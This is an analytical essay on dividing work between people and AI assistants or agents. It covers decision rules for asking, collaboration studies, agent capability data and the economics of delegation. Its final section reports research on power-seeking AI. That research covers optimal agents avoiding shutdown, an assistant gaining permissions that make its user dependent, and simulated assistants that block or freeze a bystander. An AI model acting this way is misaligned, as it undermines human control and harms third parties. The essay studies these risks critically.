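In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gave a rule for this. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an incoming email and estimated the probability, p, that the user wanted to put an appointment in the calendar. If she does want this, acting brings a gain, b, compared with doing nothing. If she doesn't, acting has a cost, c. The program should act when the expected gain is greater than the expected cost:

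p × b > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c / (c + b)

If a wrong action costs 3 and a right one gains 1, the program should act only when p is above 3/4, or 0.75.

The program can also ask first. Suppose the user always answers correctly, but answering takes time and attention worth 0.2 to the user. Asking is worth p − 0.2 on average, acting is worth 4p − 3, and waiting is worth nothing. The program should wait if p is below 0.2, ask if p is between 0.2 and about 0.93, and act if p is above that. The option to ask raises the threshold for acting from 0.75 to about 0.93.

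If the user can undo a wrong action with one click, so the loss is only 0.1, the program should never ask, and should act whenever p is above 0.09. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to current AI agents and concludes that acting first may be best if the user can easily correct the result. This works for a calendar entry on the wrong day, but less well for changes the user may overlook, such as making a vague contract clause precise.

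LookOut kept users in control in two ways. Users could set the thresholds themselves, and when the program couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing the day.

The rule protects a user's say in the result only if someone includes it in the gains and losses. As predictions improve, the program asks less, much as Empower would stop less often. A translator who wants to word a warranty clause herself gains little from a correct guess, so a designer who counted only the translator's time would set the threshold for acting too low. If the translator's gain is 0.2 instead of 1, and the program can't ask her, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.94.

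### Do questions keep users in control?

A question from the AI lets the user make a choice that the AI would otherwise have made for her, but it can also make her less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. The AI first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, an answer might respect a buyer's wish to have someone else install the lock but miss the one-week deadline.

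People who had answered the AI's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They missed errors more often on topics the AI had asked about. Horvitz's rule includes the interruption as a downside of asking, but not this loss of vigilance.

The questions also made the answers fit people's preferences better, so the experiment can't separate the effect of answering questions from that of getting a more personal answer. No one had to live with the lock they chose, either. Still, the result gives designers a reason not to assume that satisfied users are in control.

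Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, studied real people who worked with AI to plan trips, analyse tables, summarise research or make charts. They measured the effort each session took as the amount of text the user wrote plus half the amount the AI wrote. Among travel plans with the same top rating, effort varied by a factor of about 70. They then scored each session by its quality minus its effort, both measured relative to other sessions on the same task.

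| | Most productive quarter of sessions | Least productive quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI's turns with a probing question | 44% | 27% |
| Probing questions from the AI per session | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Times per session that users had to repair a misunderstanding | 0.22 | 0.83 |

The second row shows that the AI asked equally many questions in both groups, so the higher share in the first row isn't evidence that AI should ask more. The share was higher because the productive sessions were shorter, partly because of how productivity was scored. Timing is a better explanation, since the AI asked more of its questions early in the productive sessions, which may have prevented misunderstandings later. But easy sessions may have gone well from the start, and Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish the cause.

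Whether more interaction helped also depended on the task. Longer sessions tended to produce better research summaries (a correlation of +0.55) but worse charts (−0.48).

### Four ways of dividing the work

Current products divide work between the user and the AI in roughly four ways.

| Arrangement | Example | Who sets the goal | Who makes the choices along the way | When the user can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
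| Completion | The tool suggests the rest of a sentence | The user | Mostly the user | At every suggestion |
| Conversation | The user requests a draft, then changes | The user, who can revise it in each message | The AI within an answer, the user between answers | After every answer |
| Delegation with approval | An agent translates a manual and asks before sending it | The user, at the start | Mostly the agent | At approval points and at the end |
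| Continuous collaboration | The user and the AI talk while the draft takes shape | The user, who can change it at any moment | Both | Throughout |

Completion leaves the user with most of the choices but also most of the work. Delegation lets one person direct many agents, but her approval means little if they produce more than she has time to read, as happens at Anthropic.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) works out how several agents should share one person's attention. In its example, one coding agent needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and another needs to know whether customers can combine two discounts. Each agent can ask the person, search old records for the answer or continue with other parts of its task. An agent with plenty of other work may do best to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits. The best order for answering questions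 depends on all the questions waiting, so it can't be found by assessing each question separately.

The method for coordinating the agents came within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible cost in 864 artificial cases, and its average cost was 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three common rules. No people took part in the tests, and the model assumes that the person always answers correctly, which may not be true of someone who switches between ten unrelated projects.

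### More participation, with mixed results

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared levels of human participation on 397 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 simulated all the users, so the results describe how agents use human input, not how people behave. Across five older models, the share of tasks completed was on average 8.4 percentage points higher in an equal partnership than with the agent alone. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

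| Type of task | Number of tasks | Agent alone | Equal partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 30 | 13.3% | 66.7% |
| Bargaining | 27 | 7.4% | 33.3% |
| Coding | 115 | 39.1% | 52.2% |
| Retail service | 94 | 34.0% | 42.6% |
| Telecom service | 100 | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| Airline service | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |

Successes on airline tasks fell only from five to three, which could be chance, although another model, DeepSeek-V3, fell from four to two. The smallest model, Llama 8B, did no better overall with a partner. Wu and colleagues adapted the tasks so that users held information the agents needed, which partly explains the gains elsewhere.

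In coding and research, Wu and colleagues also tried giving the user more initiative by having the simulated user volunteer information at a fixed point instead of waiting for questions. The success rate rose from 52.2 to 63.5 per cent in coding and from 66.7 to 70.0 per cent in research. The agent and user now completed 27 tasks that had failed in the equal partnership, but they failed 13 that had succeeded, because the user's input came too early, was redundant or distracted the agent.

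Agents also avoided unauthorised actions more often when users could approve or block them. On tasks with actions that required permission, agents avoided unauthorised actions 51 per cent of the time when users could only answer questions, 54 per cent when they could only comment on the work, and 100 per cent when they could approve or block actions. Explicit approval is therefore the right safeguard for such actions, but the test measured only whether the agent obtained permission, not whether a busy person would refuse a bad request.

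Simulated users can make an agent's questions look more useful than they are. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a 2026 study of when long-running agents should ask questions, the simulated user answers with exactly the information the researchers removed from the task. Real users may misunderstand the question or not know the answer.

### Conversation in 200-millisecond steps

Most conversational AI takes in nothing new while it is answering, so a user who sees it going wrong has to stop it or wait. In May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab presented what it calls an interaction model, which takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text, produces 200 milliseconds of output, and repeats. If the user says "no, the other clause" during an explanation, the model can change course partway through. It can also interrupt the user, for example to point out a bug as she types it.

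For longer tasks, this model passes the whole conversation to a second model, which reasons and uses tools in the background while the first keeps talking. Continuous collaboration therefore still includes some delegation, and the user's influence on these tasks depends on how well her corrections reach the second model.

In the company's tests, the model responded after 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.57 for its fastest competitor. It scored 77.8 on a test of how well it handles interruptions, asides and background speech, compared with 54.3 for the next best model. On a test of spoken instructions and reasoning, it scored 43.4, below the 48.5 that OpenAI's best voice model scored when allowed to reason at length. Very long sessions remained difficult, and the company's larger models were too slow to use in this way.

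These results show that the model handles interruptions well, but the announcement includes no study of whether people did better work with it or had more influence over the result. In the 1997 debate, Shneiderman argued that speaking uses the short-term memory people need for solving problems, but that they can point and think at the same time. A user who talks continuously to one AI also can't supervise ten others at the same time.

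### A procedure that got in the way

Organisations can also try to improve collaboration by prescribing how employees use AI. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. They all had Microsoft's Copilot and worked in pairs on a plan for adopting AI. Half the pairs could work as they liked. The others had to discuss the plan on a video call and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript.

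The pairs with the procedure averaged 10.68 out of 22, compared with 15.63 for the pairs without it. Only 71 of 97 finished a document, compared with 93 of 97 without the procedure. Many pairs couldn't arrange the call, but even those that followed the procedure scored lower than the pairs without it. One likely reason is that Copilot wrote the draft without knowing much about the company, while the employees spent their time on coordination.

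The size of the gap is uncertain because all the free pairs worked in the morning and all the others in the afternoon. The AI that graded the documents also favoured long ones, and adjusting for length reduces the gap from about 5 points to 3.3. The experiment is good evidence against this procedure, but it doesn't show that every procedure would do harm.

### Why a tool built to decide can be a poor adviser

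Autor and Manyika argue in *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) that software designed to replace experts usually makes a bad assistant if it isn't good enough to replace them. Their main example is CheXpert, the X-ray software that didn't make radiologists more accurate in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Its developers built it to diagnose from the image alone, without the patient's history. If its estimate differs from a radiologist's, she can only choose between the two. A colleague, by contrast, could point out a spot she had overlooked, or they might reach a diagnosis that neither had considered.

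This would help explain why the radiologists counted the same evidence twice. A radiologist can't tell from a 70 per cent probability of pneumonia whether the software relied on a shadow she has already taken into account. Software built to advise her could mark the shadow. But the experiment didn't include such software, so nobody knows how much of the problem a better design would solve.

Autor and Manyika make the same comparison in aviation. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had little recent practice in flying by hand, faced at least nineteen warnings and stalled a plane that could still fly. A head-up display instead projects the plane's direction and speed into the pilot's view while the pilot flies, so there is no sudden handover if it fails. Autor and Manyika report fewer tail strikes and burst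 tyres when pilots land with such displays than with automatic landing, though pilots may use the two systems in different conditions.

They don't recommend collaboration for everything. Lifts and automatic gearboxes work almost perfectly, and their users would gain nothing by taking part. Software that handles ninety-nine cases in a hundred by itself poses a harder problem, because a skilled person must still handle the last one but gets no practice from the others.

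## Can assistants stay competitive with autonomous agents?

An assistant can compete with an autonomous agent as long as the user's contribution is worth more than the time it takes. Agents become the better choice first on small tasks where mistakes do little harm. When a lot depends on success, an agent has to come very close to the assistant's success rate before it is the better choice. But an agent that often fails can still be worth using if somebody notices the failures quickly and with little effort.

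### A break-even rule

Suppose a translation agency can give a contract either to an agent or to a translator who works with an assistant. The translator and her assistant succeed with probability p, the agent with probability q. S is the amount at stake, meaning the difference in value between success and failure, and T is the cost of the translator's time. If both options use the same amount of computing, the first is worth pS − T and the second qS. The agent is the cheaper choice when

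(p − q) × S < T

The agent is therefore the better choice as long as its success rate is less than T/S below that of the translator working with the assistant. If the translator's time costs $100 and $1,000 is at stake, that margin is 10 percentage points. With $100,000 at stake, it is 0.1 points. If the translator succeeds 97 per cent of the time with the assistant, an agent that succeeds 88 per cent of the time is the better choice in the first case, but even one that succeeds 96.8 per cent of the time is worse in the second.

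An agent that plans, tries things and starts again often costs more to run than a tool that suggests sentences, because it uses more computing. If the extra computing costs $40, the agent saves the agency $60 instead of $100, and the gap at which it breaks even on the $1,000 contract shrinks from 10 points to 6.

The translator's time, however, costs the agency more than her wage once agents exist. If she could check four agents' drafts in the hour she spends working with an assistant, the agency gives up those checks. Better agents can therefore displace assistants even if the gap in success rates stays the same. If the person's involvement lowers the success rate, as it did on average in experiments where the AI was better than the person, the agent is the better choice regardless of the stakes.

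### An agent whose work somebody checks

The agency's third option is to let the agent do the work and have the translator check it. Suppose the agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and the translator with her assistant 97 per cent. A check costs $20 of her time and catches half of the agent's failures. She redoes those contracts with the assistant, at the usual $100 each. This raises the success rate to 94.85 per cent and costs an average of $25 per contract. The table shows what each option is worth after paying for her time.

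| At stake | Agent alone | Agent with a check | Translator with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $90 | $70 | −$3 |
| $1,000 | $900 | $924 | $870 |
| $10,000 | $9,000 | $9,460 | $9,600 |
| $100,000 | $90,000 | $94,825 | $96,900 |

The agent alone is best at stakes up to about $515, the checked agent up to about $3,490, and the assistant above that. These thresholds assume that the translator catches half of the failures. If she catches 80 per cent, the checked agent succeeds 97.8 per cent of the time for $28 and beats the assistant at every stake. The two succeed equally often when she catches 72 per cent. The checked agent can do better than the assistant because a difficult contract gets two attempts instead of one.

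The example makes checking look somewhat better than it is. Contracts that an agent gets wrong are probably harder than average, so the translator would succeed with fewer than 97 per cent of them, and she would sometimes reject good work. The rule also covers only money, and so leaves out that a translator who checks finished drafts has much less influence on the wording, and gets less practice, than one who works with an assistant.

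### An economy of advisers or an economy of agents

The rule compares ways of doing one task. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) compares an economy in which AI can only advise people with one in which it can also do the work itself.

Their model starts from how people form firms. Everybody has a level of knowledge, z, which is the share of problems they can solve alone. People with less knowledge become workers, who take on problems as they come. People with more become solvers, who help when a worker is stuck. Each request takes up a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. Since a worker gets stuck on a share 1 − z of problems, one solver can help n workers:

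n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

Suppose each worker has one problem, can solve it half of the time, and otherwise asks a solver for help. If each request takes up half of the solver's time, one solver can help four workers. A solver who knows the answer to 90 per cent of problems raises each worker's success rate to 90 per cent, so the team solves 3.6 problems on average. The same five people would solve 2.9 if they worked separately. The firm exists because it frees its most knowledgeable member from routine problems.

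Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, all with the same knowledge. Computing capacity is so plentiful that there are more agents than people could work with. An autonomous agent can act as a worker, act as a solver or work alone. A non-autonomous agent can only act as a solver, so it needs a person to bring it a problem.

The table gives the wages that follow from the model when h is one half and people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1. One solved problem is worth 1.

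| Type of AI | Wage of the least knowledgeable person | Wage of the most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Solves 42.5% of problems, can only advise | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Solves 42.5% of problems, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Solves 85% of problems, can only advise | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Solves 85% of problems, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 |

The least knowledgeable people do best with an AI that can only advise. Such an AI has no other use, so competition drives its price to zero, and a person who knows nothing keeps the full 0.85 that its advice lets her produce. An autonomous agent with the same knowledge could produce 0.85 by itself, so a firm has to pay that much to use it as an adviser. It can advise two such people, and each gives up half of the 0.85 she produces to cover that price.

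The weaker autonomous AI leaves a less knowledgeable worker worse off than no AI at all. It competes for her work and draws away the best solvers, who now spend their time helping AI agents, so she has to get help from people who know less than they do. The most knowledgeable people benefit more from autonomous agents, which give them a large team of cheap workers, than from an AI that only advises, which gives them no workers and competes with them as an adviser.

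In the model, total output is always higher with autonomous AI, because some agents that can only advise have nobody to advise and sit idle. When those agents can work autonomously, they earn money for whoever owns the computers. An agent that solves 85 per cent of problems earns its owner 0.85 if it is autonomous and nothing if it can only advise, so owners have a strong reason to prefer autonomy even where most people would earn more without it.

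The result on output follows almost directly from the assumptions. In the model, autonomous AI can do everything advisory AI can do and more, and its unsupervised mistakes only waste an opportunity. In practice, a mistranslated clause in a contract can cost far more than the translation. If such losses were large enough, an economy with autonomous AI could produce less than one with advisory AI. Ide and Talamàs also assume that there is always more work than people and AI can do together. In an extension where the work runs out, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

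They use the model to explain why studies of AI at work seem to disagree. Experiments in which novices gain most have usually tested AI that advises, while job postings for office work that requires little knowledge have declined, as they would if AI were a co-worker. Most products fall between adviser and co-worker. Harvey, a legal AI system, for example, reviews documents by itself but can't argue a case in court.

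### Must every tool become an agent?

Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AI systems that only inform people will lose to systems that act, for two reasons. First, a person who has to approve and carry out every action is slow and expensive, so anyone who removes that person gains an advantage. Second, an agent can choose what to try next and learn from what happens, so it should become more capable than a system that only answers questions.

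Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson expect assistants to stay competitive because an autonomous system needs near-perfect reliability and an assistant doesn't. In the break-even rule, they focus on (p − q) × S, the losses from an agent's additional mistakes, while Branwen's economic argument is about T, the cost of the person's time, which an agent always saves. Either amount can be larger.

Branwen's argument about intelligence is weaker against assistants than it first appears, because an assistant can run on the same model as an autonomous agent. Developers do train models by letting them act and rewarding success, and this has made the models much better at programming and mathematics. But the assistant benefits from that training too, so the competition is between a model alone and the same model with a user. Language models also get much of their ability from predicting existing text, which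 doesn't require them to act.

The economists' claim is too strong where failures are easy to see, because an agent that is far from flawless can still be worth trying. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, worth $300, and she needs 15 minutes, worth $25, to tell whether an agent's attempt worked. If she tries the agent first and does the task herself when it fails, she spends $25 every time and saves $300 whenever the agent succeeds. Leaving aside computing costs, the attempt pays off on average if the agent succeeds more than about 8 per cent of the time (25 divided by 300). But the economists are right where failures are invisible and expensive, as with a wrong liability cap in a contract.

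### What agents now complete without help

Evidence from late 2026 shows agents doing long tasks alone, but mostly tasks whose answers a computer can check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured what METR calls the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half of the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

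A model that fails half the time can be excellent for tasks where a test reveals each failure and useless for tasks without one. With a test, a firm can run the agent again after each failure. If four attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 94 per cent of the time, though the real figure would be lower because repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reasons. Without a test, the firm would not know which of the four answers to use.

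Two reanalyses of METR's earlier data show how far to trust these numbers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation, but errors in estimating how long tasks take people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would put the 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so the early growth in horizons overstates how much the models had improved.

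Agents are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But the gap is closing here too. METR rates test designs by newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while models' designs from a year earlier were clearly below it.

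AI companies have begun to publish how well agents do on their employees' own work, which is messier than a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, estimates that agents finished, without human intervention, 46 per cent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the figure for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The tasks changed over this period, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

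Success rates varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. On the figures in the researcher's example above, an agent that succeeds 46 per cent of the time lowers the average cost of a three-hour task from $300 to $187, so it is rational to delegate work that the agent will probably get wrong. That saving depends on a person being able to recognise a failure in 15 minutes, but OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop".

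Computing is no longer a minor cost either. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the highest use at $23,000 a day. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but other firms do. For them, an agent is cheaper only if it saves more in staff time than it adds in computing costs.

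*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam extrapolates METR's trend to a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. By Naam's calculation, this is 133 times the comparable figure for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure at Google (about 9 minutes). The gap is partly due to the method, since METR did not measure the 26.7 hours directly and some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But OpenAI has also observed that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

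Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). At Anthropic, Claude led 26 per cent of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, The Rundown AI reports. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Claude itself provided some of the ratings used to measure this.

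These percentages measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that one company is ahead. Google's figure also doesn't measure how much the people added, because a programmer who redesigns a change and one who corrects a variable name both count as contributing.

So far, neither Branwen nor the three economists have been proved right. These companies began using agents widely long before the agents were nearly flawless, because researchers can often see when an agent has failed. But the companies with the best agents and the strongest reasons to save staff time have not removed people from most of the work. It is hard to say how long that will last, given that the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

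### Mathematics from one prompt and with a guide

Mathematics is the best place to compare agents with assistants, because a computer can check a finished proof. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so people spent hardly any time on each one. In October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts by the model, with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, or about 9 per cent.

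People had to spend time on the results instead. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reports. About 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A mathematician has to read the arguments in the others.

The two most striking results of the following weeks came from people who guided an AI. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Alpöge guided the approach, but he recalls in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

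On 2 December Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of algebraic objects called class groups. A team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano found the proof, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

We can't tell from the three projects whether guidance makes the difference between many modest theorems and a few great ones. The projects used different models on different problems, and mathematicians tend to offer their help on the most important problems. To measure how much the guidance added, an experiment would have to give the same model the same problem with and without a mathematician. Alpöge's account suggests that guidance mattered most at the beginning, when somebody had to choose an approach.

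The break-even rule explains the division of labour without assuming any difference in what agents and guided models can do. Spending one week on each of 4,000 problems would take a mathematician about 80 years, and few of the answers would be worth a week's work. For a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, months of a mathematician's time are negligible compared with the value of a proof, so even a slightly better chance of success justifies them.

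Most research has no equivalent of Lean. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research, mostly in computing. Of these, 83 per cent released their code, but only 38 per cent released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38 per cent reported any method of checking that a result was new. Formal proof is the clearest exception in the survey, because a proof checker, not the model, determines whether an answer is accepted. In other fields someone still has to look for weak comparisons and invented citations, and using the system saves no time if that checking takes as long as the work itself.

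### Companies that bet on collaboration

Some companies expect people to remain worth including. Thinking Machines Lab is the clearest case. It tries to make taking part quicker with an interaction model that takes in what the user says while it is still answering. Under the rule, such a product can win by raising p or lowering T. If better conversation cut the cost of the translator's time on a $1,000 contract from $100 to $40, an agent could be at most 4 points worse, instead of 10, and still compete. The rule depends on whether users finish sooner or get better results, and the company's tests didn't measure either.

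Thinking Machines Lab also sells Tinker, a service that lets customers train open models on their own data. This fits the idea that people should shape their AI, though a customer could just as well use Tinker to train an agent that replaces its staff.

Humans&, founded by former employees of Anthropic, xAI and Google, wants to build AI that helps groups of people coordinate instead of serving single users. It raised $480 million in January 2026, before releasing a product. The funding is evidence that investors believe in the idea, but well-funded ideas can still fail, and investors have put far more into companies that develop agents.

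Demand for agents inside OpenAI is harder to reconcile with these bets. The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical, but the respondents know the agents well.

### Where assistants keep an edge

Assistants have an advantage when the user hasn't settled on a goal. A translator's client may realize he wants a softer tone only when he reads the second draft, and an agent that shows him nothing until the whole manual is finished learns this too late. Better agents can reduce this advantage by showing samples early or predicting what clients usually want. But where the user has yet to decide, there is no right answer to predict, so some of the advantage should last. These decisions may take little of the user's time, though. Choosing between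 two tones takes five minutes, and an agent could do everything after that.

Choosing what to work on at all is a larger version of the same advantage. OpenAI wrote in an earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system. Some of this is judgement that agents may acquire. The researchers interviewed for the November report said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

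Private knowledge is a more fragile advantage, since an agent can learn much of it from the translator's mail and past corrections. She keeps an advantage only in knowledge that nobody has recorded yet, such as what the client said over lunch, and knowledge she refuses to share. She picks up new unrecorded knowledge every day, but she may not always be in a position to refuse.

Liability keeps people involved even when an agent could do the work alone. If a court or professional body holds a named person responsible for a translation, somebody has to sign it. At Anthropic, Claude can find and repair a fault in a data pipeline and test the repair, but it then asks an engineer whether to put the repair into use. Such an arrangement can last as long as the law or the employer requires it, but a required signature doesn't ensure that anyone checks the work. A translator who signs forty documents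 a day without time to read them is only there to take the blame. Insurers could also make the signature unnecessary by covering an agent's errors for a premium. If the premium is less than the cost of the translator's time, firms will ask lawmakers to let them buy insurance instead.

Assistants have an advantage on high-stakes tasks for as long as the user improves the result. With $10 million at stake and $1,000 of the user's time, involving the user is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than a hundredth of a percentage point. An agent would need a flawless record over years before anyone could be sure that the user added less than that. Such tasks may stay with assistants long after agents have taken over routine ones.

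But the same arithmetic favors leaving the user out when she makes the result worse. If an agent is right 99.9 per cent of the time and a person who can overrule it lowers that to 99.8, the difference on a $10 million decision is $10,000, ten times the cost of her time. The case for leaving her out grows with the stakes. Someone who still wants to be in charge of such decisions needs a reason other than accuracy, for instance that the decision is hers to make.

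## Does amplifying users keep power from gathering elsewhere?

Amplifying users does not by itself keep power from gathering elsewhere. An AI assistant may help a translator do more every year while also gaining access to her accounts, hindering her colleagues and making her dependent on its provider. Even if every worker gains from such a tool, firms and governments may come to need workers less and so have less reason to listen to them.

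### Would an assistant seek power for itself?

Some researchers expect capable AI agents to seek power whatever their goals are, because money, computing capacity and staying in operation help with nearly any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a formal version of part of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their model is a world with a finite number of states and a reward function that assigns a reward to each state. A state's power is roughly the reward an agent could go on to collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

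Suppose an agent that cares about its long-run average reward can settle in any of four states. One is shutdown, and it can reach the other three only by staying on. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 1 to the four states. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, so the best policy is to accept shutdown in those six and avoid it in the other 18. With a thousand states, only one arrangement in a thousand would make shutdown the best choice. In this sense, "most" reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

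The theorem covers only optimal policies, although *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to policies that systems learn in training. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The theorem also counts every arrangement of rewards equally, but developers choose rewards for a purpose.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how much depends on this way of counting. If the shutdown state is replaced with twenty states in which the agent only counts sheep, 20 of the 23 states involve sheep, so about 87 per cent of arrangements favour counting them. Presumably a real agent would value twenty nearly identical states about equally, but then the number of states is little help in predicting its behaviour, which also weakens the argument about shutdown. Thorstad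 adds that agents can find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it, just as most people could use more money but few would rob a bank for it.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the usefulness of power for many different goals is more likely to predict an agent's behaviour when the agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That makes sense because access to a calendar helps with only a few goals, while control of everything helps with almost all of them. This is a reason to limit what an agent could obtain, even if nobody knows its goals.

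An assistant trained to widen its user's options has a specific goal, so we learn little about it by counting random goals. But it may still gain power because that helps the user. Suppose a translator can win any one of four contracts, which gives her 2 bits of empowerment. If she lets her assistant negotiate for her, she can win any one of eight, or 3 bits. After a year, the clients are used to dealing with the assistant, and without it she would have only two contracts to choose from, or 1 bit. An assistant that maximised her empowerment while it was working would always seek this permission.

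Heitzig and Potham correct for dependence by assuming a small chance that the assistant will fail, but that isn't enough here. If that chance is q, her average empowerment with the permission is 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q bits, which is more than the 2 bits she has without the permission as long as q is below one half. A stricter rule would forbid the assistant to reduce what she can do without it, so the assistant could negotiate only if it also kept her in touch with the clients.

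### When one user's gain is another person's loss

An assistant can also serve its user at other people's expense. A manager's scheduling assistant might reserve the few good meeting rooms before anyone else can, without knowing that others need them. Yang and colleagues studied this in simulations on a five-by-five grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal that moved once they reached it, and boxes could block their way.

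One version of the assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and another learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander. The researchers measured how much the bystander's actions influenced the situation three steps later, and compared this with the bystander's influence when the assistant acted at random. Each row of the table shows how often the bystander lost influence across 100 random layouts.

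| What the assistant could do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two objectives in the first two rows could be due to chance. In the last row, the assistant that inferred goals learned to freeze the bystander whenever the two people came close to each other. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing anyone.

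Maximising empowerment caused harm in other ways. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the game. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner. Both assistants left the box there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

These percentages are shares of layouts, so they don't measure how much influence the bystander lost. The assistant that acted at random presumably also froze the bystander sometimes, which makes the last row's comparison lenient. The simulated bystanders followed fixed plans, but real colleagues would react, for example by complaining about the meeting rooms.

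As a remedy, the researchers trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 110 layouts. The ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander in 106 of them. With the new assistant, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of those 106 and didn't clearly change in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The layouts may have been unusual, since the ordinary assistant did harm in 96 per cent of them, far more often than in the main experiment. Somebody also has to decide how much weight to give the bystander, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

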